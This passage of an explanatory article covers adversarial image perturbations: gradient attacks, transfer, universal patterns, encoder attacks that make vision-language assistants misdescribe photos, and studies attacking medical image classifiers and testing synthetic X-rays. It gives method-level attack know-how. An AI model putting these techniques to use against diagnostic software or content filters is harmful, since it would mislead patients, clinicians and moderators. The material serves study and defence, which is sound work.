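# Adversarial image perturbations in medical AI and in online information

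## How a small change to an image can change what an AI system sees

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an AI system give a wrong output while the image looks unchanged to people. The person making the change uses the AI system itself, or a similar one, to calculate how to adjust each pixel so that thousands of tiny adjustments together cause an error. A chest X-ray altered this way looks the same to a radiologist, but screening software may report a different finding. The same technique can get a photograph past an automated content filter or make an AI assistant describe something that is not in the picture. Visible edits, words placed inside a picture and wholly synthetic images can also mislead AI systems, but they work differently.

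Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect in deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image-reading AI. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it answer "ostrich". For every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly notice. In a test on pictures of handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

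### Images, classifiers and vision-language models

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Software usually divides these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Many image models first resize each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each label it knows. With two labels, such as "disease" and "no disease", a single score is enough. This score is usually expressed as log-odds, so a score of zero means a probability of 50%, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any score s into a probability. The classifier computes the score using weights, often millions of them, which are set during training. A loss function, L, measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training program uses calculus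 to find which direction to move each weight to reduce L, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times.

The same calculus can be applied to the image. With the weights held fixed, it gives the direction in which each pixel value should change to make L *larger*. Most of the results on adversarial perturbations come from gradient attacks, a family of methods that change pixels in this way.

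A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Its image encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that summarise what each patch and the whole image contain. Its text generator then uses these embeddings and the question to write the answer. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept images, but their makers do not publish how the visual parts work.

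### From gradient to perturbation

An attacker who wants the image to look unchanged usually limits how much any single pixel value can change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. With a budget of 8/255, no value changes by more than eight of the 255 brightness levels, though all 150,528 values in the image may change at once. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one.

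The budget only approximates invisibility, so a change within it may still be visible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it as a natural notion of similarity and leaves fuller measures of what people perceive to later work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 8/255 for most of its attacks on commercial assistants and reports that the changes were barely noticeable in some pictures and more apparent in others.

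The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The gradient, ∇L, is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes a widely reproduced example in which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

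One step relies on the slope at the original image, and in a deep network the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh each time:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step, α, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
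4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the "projection".
5. Go back to step 2, until the loss stops rising or the allotted steps run out.

Each step is x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ), where Π pulls the image back within the allowed amount of change. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker computes the loss for that answer and changes the image to reduce it instead of increasing it.

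Mądry and colleagues tested how close this procedure comes to the worst possible change by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that later work showed the one-step method understates a model's vulnerability. A model that correctly classifies images altered by the one-step method may still misclassify those altered by the iterated version.

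### A worked example

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the log-odds of disease. Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and an image scores −0.5. That score corresponds to a 38% probability of disease, so the classifier outputs "no disease".

An attacker who can change each value by up to 2/255, about 0.0078, raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds less than a hundred-thousandth to the score, but all 150,528 changes together add 1.18. The score rises to +0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 66%, and the answer flips.

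If each value instead changes by the same amount in a random direction, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.003. Changes of the same size move the score nearly 400 times as much when their directions are calculated.

| Change to the image | Shift in log-odds | New score | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
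| None | 0 | −0.50 | 38% |
| Random signs, 2/255 | about ±0.003 | −0.50 | 38% |
| Worst direction, 1/255 | +0.59 | +0.09 | 52% |
| Worst direction, 2/255 | +1.18 | +0.68 | 66% |
| Worst direction, 8/255 | +4.72 | +4.22 | 99% |

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst change of at most ε per input shifts the score by ε × m × n. Larger images have more inputs, so the shift grows with image size even when ε stays fixed. The shift from random noise grows only with the square root of the number of inputs.

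"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this argument on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. These changes are much larger than a photograph needs, because the digit images have only 784 pixels and so there are fewer changes to add up.

The example makes the attack look slightly easier than it is, because it lets every pixel move both ways, although a pure black pixel cannot get darker, and makes all the weights equal in size. More importantly, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so a single step is already the best possible attack. In a deep network, the gradient can change as the image changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether the network behaved linearly between an image and its one-step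 adversarial version. It did not, and it was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The arithmetic therefore shows how tiny changes can accumulate, but it does not predict how large a budget any given deep network will withstand.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. Hospitals and platforms seldom release the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images and see the outputs, or has no access to the model before the attack.

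One black-box method, which requires no knowledge of the network's interior, is trial and error. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) changed a randomly chosen pixel, or a small set of them, and observed how the output changed. This requires many queries, which may be impractical on a system that logs its traffic or charges for each image.

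The other route is transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to mislead another. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a stand-in model, often called a surrogate, and sends the resulting image to the real target. In Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments, perturbations computed for one small digit classifier raised the error of a similar one from zero to 20.3%, while stronger random noise left it at zero. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, where the error was only 6.6%.

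*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains that, to a first approximation, a perturbation computed on one model transfers to another when its direction also raises the target model's loss, which depends on how well the two models' gradients align. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier also scores the image at −0.5 and has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first classifier's on only 60% of the inputs. The perturbation computed on the first classifier still raises the second's score by 0.24, about 80 times the effect of random noise, but too little to flip the answer. The answer flips once the signs agree on about 71% of inputs, so an attack can carry over between models that only partly resemble each other.

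The term "black-box" covers attacks of very different difficulty. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) computed their black-box attacks on a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target. An attacker facing a commercial product usually has no such model. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that closed vision-language models remain vulnerable to perturbations computed on other models, but that existing methods transfer only to a limited extent across products that differ in design.

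An attack's success depends on its goal as much as on the attacker's access to the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues measured both using photographs of ten public figures, each perturbed towards each of the other nine, and asked four vision-language models who was shown in the resulting 90 images. The models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the person the attackers had chosen in 22% to 54%. Hiding something from a model is much easier than making it report something specific. When the perturbation budget was 4/255, half the usual one in that study, targeted success fell to nearly zero for all four models.

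Papers summarise such results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wanted, under conditions that vary between tests. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) had the attacked model describe both the perturbed picture and the target picture, then had another AI model score the two descriptions for similarity. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success. A 60% success rate on this test therefore measures something very different from a 60% rate of wrong diagnoses.

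Most perturbations are made for a single image, but a universal perturbation is one pattern that misleads a model on most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through 10,000 images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest change that altered the label, then kept the whole pattern within a limit of 10 brightness levels. On 50,000 images not used to build them, the finished patterns changed the label in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the network. A pattern computed on one network, VGG-19, also changed 54% to 74% of labels on five others. These attacks were untargeted, so any change of label counted.

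With a universal pattern, an attacker does not have to calculate a new perturbation for each image. This would matter to someone who could tamper with a stream of images but not study them individually. The linear example shows why such patterns can exist, since the worst perturbation there is ε times the signs of the weights and does not depend on the image.

### Moving an encoder's representation

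A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, and the attacker may not know what the user will ask. Attacks on these models therefore tend to leave the text generator alone and work on the image encoder. The attacker picks a source image, which people will see, and a target image, which has the content the model should report. Projected gradient descent then alters the source, within the budget, until its embedding lies as close as possible to the target's. Zhang and colleagues write the task as

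maximise Σ sim( f(x′), f(target) ), subject to ‖x′ − source‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is an encoder and sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers, drawn as arrows, point the same way. The sum runs over several publicly available encoders of the CLIP type, which training has taught to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Using several at once discourages a solution that exploits the quirks of one. Because CLIP places words and pictures in the same space, the target can also be a phrase.

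This kind of attack affects more than a label, because a text generator of the kind described above receives only the encoder's output, not the pixels. If the encoder produces roughly the same numbers for a perturbed photograph as for a picture of a toy, the caption, the safety judgement and the answer to "what is this?" will all be based on numbers that represent a toy. The attacker needs no access to the question and no influence over the text generator, which works normally on the wrong input.

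The substitution is rarely complete. Zhang and colleagues showed the assistant Claude Opus 4.6 a portrait of a woman next to a copy perturbed towards a man, and it described two different people. But when asked which picture had been manipulated, it and the other models tested picked the right one from the visible noise. Printed text is also hard to override. To mislead models about packets of medicine, the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255, four times their usual one, and even then the answers often mentioned the original text. These perturbations change answers about what a picture broadly shows more reliably than answers about what is written in it.

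The computation needed to make these perturbations is a modest obstacle. Finlayson and colleagues used 20 steps of projected gradient descent against medical classifiers, and Yuan and colleagues used 300 steps of a related method against commercial assistants. Zhang and colleagues used 15,000 steps, but most of the gain came in the first 10,000.

### Why perturbations work

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the space of possible images that random sampling would almost never hit. Later work undermined this view by finding that adversarial examples fill dense regions rather than being isolated points, according to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

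The worked example follows the explanation given by Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that networks are close enough to linear for tiny changes across many dimensions to add up to a large change in output. Two findings support this explanation. Plain linear models are also vulnerable, and a one-step attack derived from the assumption of linearity works on deep networks. The explanation could also account for why images that fool one model often fool another, since models that learn the same task tend to arrive at similar weights. However, other work has found that deep networks are unusually nonlinear in adversarial directions, which is evidence against it.

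In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a rival explanation based on the data. They argued that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, so it relies on these as readily as on features people use, such as ears and tails. A perturbation alters the faint patterns.

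The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, the researchers chose a label at random, perturbed the picture until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. The researchers trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Almost nothing but the perturbations linked the pictures to their labels in the training set, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

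Follow-up work found that some visible features had leaked slightly into the new labels. Such a leak can't explain the result of a harsher version of the experiment, in which each wrong label followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Anything the classifier learned from visible features would have lowered its test score, but it still scored 43.7%.

The account explains transfer because separate models trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They found that transferred perturbations most often misled the designs that learned best from the mislabelled collection.

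The researchers who proposed this explanation acknowledged that it does not cover every case. Others have built perturbations that do not transfer between models and from which a new classifier learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Retraining a model would probably remove such a blind spot, whereas the next model will also tend to learn a pattern that is truly in the data. An attacker who cannot see inside the target depends on weaknesses that models share, so the attacks most relevant to closed commercial systems are probably those that persist after retraining.

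The phrase "patterns that people do not use" also needs qualifying, because people can recognise shapes in some perturbations. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations computed on many different networks and found recognisable shapes, including a frog. When Zhang and colleagues optimised random pixels towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk appeared, with fragments of the words. At least some of what transfers between models is a faint image of the target.

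A more recent proposal attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each interferes slightly with the others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common classifier that computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. Natural images activate few features at a time, so the interference stays small. An adversarial image can activate combinations of features that never occur in natural images, with all their interference pushing in the same direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted yet. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*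 (2026) tries to combine this explanation with the features account, but still treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

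## Which altered images count as adversarial perturbations

Researchers and journalists use the word "adversarial" for images that mislead AI in quite different ways. Their reports often cover computed perturbations alongside visible edits, written words, AI-generated pictures and ordinary degradation from scanning and compression. These differ in who or what misreads the image and in how much its maker has to know, so proof that one of them works, or that somebody has used it, is weak evidence about the others.

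*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial attack as one that aims to change a model's prediction while preserving what the medical image shows, such as whether the patient is healthy or diseased. It separates these attacks from manipulations that change what the image shows by adding or removing signs of disease. This distinction suggests testing an altered image by showing it to a competent radiologist who has never seen the original. If the radiologist reads it as they would have read the original but the model does not, the change may be a perturbation. If the radiologist's reading changes too, the alteration has changed the image's content.

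To count as an adversarial perturbation, a change also has to be calculated. Visible obfuscation is noise, blur, an overlay or a colour change that someone adds to get an image past a filter. Embedded text is words that someone places in an image for an AI system to read, and perhaps to follow or believe. A synthetic image is one that AI has wholly or partly generated and that both people and machines take for real. Ordinary degradation is unintended, and includes sensor noise, differences in calibration between scanners, and compression artefacts.

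| Kind | Who misreads the image | What the maker must know | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | The machine | The model's weights, a similar model, or the model's answers to many queries | A faint pattern, clearest when someone amplifies it or compares the file with the original |
| Visible obfuscation | The machine; people see the edit and usually the content as well | That a filter exists, and what gets past it | The edit itself |
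| Embedded text | The machine; people can read the words if they notice them | That the system reads text, and which wording affects it | The words |
| Synthetic image | Both, about where the image came from | How to use an image generator | Sometimes unnatural smoothness or symmetry; no matching scan in the scanner's own records |
| Ordinary degradation | Possibly both | Nothing, as there is no maker | Noise or artefacts that recur across images from the same equipment |

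Models also make mistakes on unaltered images. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, on 206 real clinical images. In 258 of its 412 responses, the model reported findings that were not in the image. A wrong answer therefore proves tampering only if the same model answered correctly before the change.

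### Cases near the boundaries

Suppose someone uses a generative model to paint healthy tissue over a lung tumour. The result is a partly synthetic image rather than an adversarial perturbation, even though most of the scan is still real and the edit may cover only a small patch. The evidence of the tumour is gone, so a radiologist and a diagnostic model may both report a clear lung, and both will have read the picture correctly. CT-GAN, a system that researchers built to add and remove tumours in CT scans, also produces partly synthetic images. *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists* (Allegretto, 2021) describes research on the same kind of image, in which more than two-thirds of a set of fake breast images fooled an AI model. A high figure in such a test means that the fakes were convincing, but it does not measure how the model copes with computed noise.

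Bortsova and colleagues limited their study to perturbations partly because they thought edits of this kind were less likely. Generative methods were hard to train and control, whereas noise below a small limit was sure to look realistic. That was a fair judgement at the time, but newer image generators have weakened it. *RoentMod* describes a model that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray from a text prompt. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 745 of 800 edited X-rays realistic. The model added pneumonia in 89% of the cases where the prompt asked for it, but lung nodules in only 70%.

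*Seeing beyond the pixels*, a research page from the technology company Thoughtworks, describes abusive messages hidden in the light and dark areas of an innocent-looking scene, such as the dark clothing of a crowd. Viewers see the crowd up close and the words only from further away. Thoughtworks calls this an adversarial attack, but it fits better under visible obfuscation, since the maker needs no access to a model and the message works only if people can read it. It is also not embedded text in the sense used here, because the maker wants the machine to miss the words.

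The remedy also shows how different these images are from adversarial perturbations. Thoughtworks shrinks the picture, blurs it and raises the contrast, which makes the words easier for a model to detect, much as squinting does for a person. The company measured 92% accuracy on these images for a system using such corrections, compared with 38% to 58% for four vision-language models it had trained on similar illusions.

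Photographs that artists have altered to disrupt AI training are the hardest to classify. Artists' protective tools use a model to compute small changes that leave the picture looking much the same to people, so the result is an adversarial perturbation by construction. But most attacks mislead a finished model as it processes the altered image, whereas these changes are meant to corrupt what a future model learns from the image, so that it later produces wrong outputs for other inputs. It makes sense to count these photographs as adversarial perturbations, but even widespread use of them would not show that anyone is misleading a hospital's diagnostic software or a platform's filter.

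### The 2026 study of synthetic X-rays

In March 2026 *Radiology* published a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues on whether radiologists and AI models can recognise AI-generated X-rays. News headlines included The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, which added "and even AI itself". The study did not test whether the images caused AI to give wrong diagnoses, though a reader could easily take this wording to mean that they did.

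*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study of 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, with between 0 and 40 years of experience. They saw two sets of X-rays, 264 images in total, half of them real. The first set had 154 images of various parts of the body, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had generated 77 of them. The second had 110 chest X-rays, of which 55 came from RoentGen, an open-source generator developed at Stanford.

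In the first phase, the radiologists did not know what the study was about. They rated the technical quality of the 154 images, gave diagnoses, and then answered a question about whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 radiologists reported that the set contained AI-generated X-rays, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The release's ambiguous statement that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images" therefore refers to the share of radiologists, and does not measure how many of the 77 fakes any of them caught. With only 17 participants, the true share among radiologists could plausibly be from about 20% to 65%. Many had no reason to suspect anything, since 76% did not know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, according to Blum, in *AI-generated X-rays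 stump radiologists*.

In the second phase, the researchers told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to sort the real from the fake. Their mean accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than others. On the RoentGen chest X-rays, mean accuracy was 70%. The release gives 62% to 78% as the range of individual scores, but the abstract gives the same figures as the 95% confidence interval of the mean, so individual scores may have varied more widely.

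Four AI models did the same sorting task on the ChatGPT images in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026). Their accuracies were 85.1% for GPT-4o, 82.5% for GPT-5, 59.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini sorted 87 of 154 images correctly, compared with about 77 expected from guessing. GPT-4o did best on images it had made itself, and its accuracy fell to 75.5% on those from RoentGen.

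These results are not evidence about adversarial perturbations, because nobody took a real X-ray that a model read correctly and calculated a change to make the model misread it. The reported accuracies measure how well the models distinguished AI-generated X-rays from authentic ones, not how well they identified disease. A model that mistakes a generated X-ray of a fracture for a real patient's is wrong about the image's origin, but it can still correctly report that the image shows a fracture.

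The radiologists diagnosed both fake and real images with about 92% accuracy, according to a summary by JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. They could see what the images showed, but many could not tell that the fake ones were not of real patients. Tordjman warned of fraudulent claims and planted records. Someone who wants to commit that kind of fraud does not need to know anything about the hospital's diagnostic AI.

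Radiologists also struggle to recognise images from newer generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays mixed with 1,280 synthetic ones from OpenAI and Google models. The radiologists recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real ones. They recognised 56.1% of the images generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a real X-ray of a healthy person. This gap suggests that disease added to a real scan is harder to spot than a scan generated from text alone. The study's design differs too much from Tordjman's to compare their scores directly.

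### Ordinary noise and the "danger zone"

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary image noise as an attack. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, audited a chest X-ray classifier with Nigerian primary health centres in mind. They further trained DenseNet121, a widely used network, on 600 X-rays to tell COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs apart, and tested it on 150 more. Accuracy was 89.3% on the unaltered images and 62.0% after a one-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.021, or about 5/255.

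The audit argues that scanner calibration, JPEG compression and network transmission produce changes of comparable size, and that clinical AI systems "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone". If this were true, hospitals would be seeing adversarial failures every day without any attacker.

The evidence for the comparison of sizes is weak. Gabriel and Yusuf measured no compressed or recalibrated X-rays. They cite two sources, one of which, judging by its title, is about intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks on computer networks. Their audit also cannot show where the danger zone begins, because they tested 15 evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.3, and the smallest above zero was 0.021.

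The argument would still fail with better measurements of size, because two changes of equal size can have very different effects. In the linear example, a computed change moved the score nearly 400 times as far as random noise of the same size did.

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) measured the difference on the same network design and type of image. They computed a single pattern to add to every chest X-ray, limited to about ten brightness levels per pixel, nearly twice the audit's limit. It changed DenseNet121's answer on 71.7% of test images, while a random pattern of the same nominal size changed it on 4.1%. When they limited the pattern's total energy instead of its largest value, the figures were 69.8% and 3.9%.

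Studies of other classifiers have had similar results. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that random noise must be much larger than the smallest computed change to flip a label. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random changes five times as large as the smallest successful attack typically misled the network on fewer than 5% of images.

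The argument from size would also imply that ordinary rounding can harm classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) tested attacks on chest X-ray classifiers that changed each pixel by at most 0.3/255 or 1/255 of the brightness range, and concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than ordinary photographs. Rounding a pixel to the nearest whole brightness level can change it by up to 0.5/255. If size were what mattered, saving an X-ray as an ordinary 8-bit file could do as much harm as the weaker attack, and classifiers would do badly on the 8-bit files researchers routinely use to test them.

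Ordinary degradation may still cause errors. In Hirano and colleagues' tests on photographs of skin lesions, random patterns changed up to 16.7% of answers, depending on the network. *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a classifier, constructed as an example, that would score about 91% on clean photographs but only 11% on the same photographs with random noise. Compression and calibration differences also alter images in ways that random noise does not. JPEG systematically discards fine detail, and a calibration difference can brighten or darken a whole image. If a classifier relies on fine texture or overall brightness, such changes could hurt it more than random noise of the same size. The effect therefore has to be measured for each model and each type of degradation.

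A study that could support the audit's claim would need several things that the audit lacks:

1. Pairs of images from before and after real degradation. For compression and transmission, these are the files at either end of a clinic's own system. For calibration, researchers could scan the same test object on several machines.
2. The classifier's answers on both images of each pair, with no attacker involved, and a count of how many correct answers became wrong.
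3. Controls of the same size, including random noise, a computed perturbation, and that perturbation with its pixels shuffled, which keeps the size but destroys the direction.
4. A measure of how far the real degradation lines up with the loss gradient. If the signs agree on about half the pixels, the match is no better than chance.

It would also need more than 150 test images, since a fall of four percentage points in a set of 150 is only six images. It should use a classifier that clinics already use. Gabriel and Yusuf acknowledge that training on only 200 images per class may have caused overfitting, in which a model fits its training images too closely, and that clinical models with large-scale training may not have this problem.

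In the audit, Gabriel and Yusuf blurred the attacked X-rays as a defence, and accuracy fell from 61.3% to 34.7%, about what guessing would give. This may be because the classifier performs poorly on any blurred image, attacked or not. They did not report its accuracy on blurred X-rays that had not been attacked. If that also falls to about a third, clinics with poor equipment would have reason to worry about the classifier even if they never receive a perturbed image.

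## Attacks on AI that classifies medical images

Since 2018, researchers have shown that small computed changes to medical images can reduce the accuracy of AI classifiers from about 90% to zero. They tested research models that they had trained themselves or downloaded. None of the seven studies below tested a marketed device, and the studies differ widely in how much help they gave the attacker.

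### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues trained three yes-or-no classifiers on public image collections, following well-known published designs. They trained one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had permitted the sale of the first AI system that could diagnose from images without a clinician's input. That system also detected diabetic eye disease, but Finlayson and colleagues did not test it.

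All three models were versions of ResNet-50, a standard network. They were pre-trained to sort everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and then trained further on medical images. The perturbation budget was 0.02, which is about five brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and half that if they run from −1 to 1. The black-box attacks used a surrogate model of the same design.

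The researchers also tested patches. A patch is a picture that the attacker pastes over part of an image. The attacker computes it to work on any image, in any position and at any angle. Because a patch is conspicuous, it is not an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense. As a control, the researchers pasted in ordinary medical images that the model had classified most confidently. The table gives the models' accuracy.

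| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbed, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbed, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The white-box attacks reduced the models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 0%, which is much worse than guessing. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, higher than on unaltered images, so a hospital could not catch the errors by having people check only the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

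The last row shows why accuracy alone can be misleading. The ordinary patch barely changed the chest X-ray model's accuracy, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell from 0.94 to 0.54. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. With the patch, the model could hardly tell diseased images from healthy ones. Its accuracy probably stayed high because most of the X-rays were normal, so a model that nearly always answers "no" would usually be right.

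### Whether medical images are easier to attack

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, by Ma and colleagues, used the same three tasks and network design to test how small the perturbation budget could be. In white-box tests with a budget of 1/255, three iterated attacks reduced the research models' accuracy to at most 0.4%. The one-step method reduced it to under 2% on retinal photographs and X-rays, and to 30% on skin images. Models that had more diseases to choose from were less accurate under attack. With a budget of 0.3/255, projected gradient descent reduced an X-ray model's accuracy to 0.56% when it had two possible answers and to 0.08% when it had four.

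These results show that the models were fragile, but they are weaker evidence that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs. For ordinary photographs, Ma and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that targeted attacks often need changes larger than 8/255. Targeted attacks have to produce one chosen answer out of many, whereas a yes-or-no classifier has only one wrong answer. Untargeted attacks on ordinary photographs can work with tiny changes, as with the panda classified as a gibbon. The X-ray model had also probably learned little about collapsed lungs, since its AUC on unaltered images was only 0.61, despite 94% accuracy.

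Ma and colleagues gave two reasons why medical models might be vulnerable to attack. First, they mapped which parts of an image most affected the output and found that these regions were much larger in some medical images than in ordinary photographs, which gives an attacker more pixels worth changing. The second reason, which they emphasized more, is that networks built to sort photographs into many categories are too complex for a simple medical question. To test this, they changed images step by step in two adversarial directions and plotted the loss, which rose steeply around the medical images and stayed nearly flat around the ordinary ones. But every model they attacked was a ResNet-50, so the study does not show that a smaller network would be harder to fool.

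Ma and colleagues also found that the perturbations were easy to detect. A simple detector that used the network's internal values just before its final output separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.98 for every attack and task. Detectors trained on one kind of attack recognised the other kinds perfectly. On ordinary photographs, similar detectors often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. Ma and colleagues suggested that distortions stand out in medical images because the network's internal representation of these images is simple and covers a small area. However, the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both.

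### When the attacker has only a stand-in

Bortsova and colleagues studied the attacker they considered most realistic, who cannot access the target model's weights or send it test images and so has to compute perturbations on a surrogate model. Finlayson's black-box attacker had a surrogate that matched the target in design and pre-training, and earlier medical studies also gave the attacker the target's training data. Bortsova and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time.

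Researchers trained models of two designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and cancer spread in images of lymph-node tissue. They split the development images for each task into two halves, with no patient in both, so that the surrogate model used to compute the attack could be trained on different patients from the target model. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels. At this limit, perturbations with their pixels shuffled lowered AUC by no more than 0.01, so the damage came from the computed pattern. The table shows AUC, averaged over the two designs and over one-step and iterated attacks.

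| Target model and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained target, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, surrogate pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
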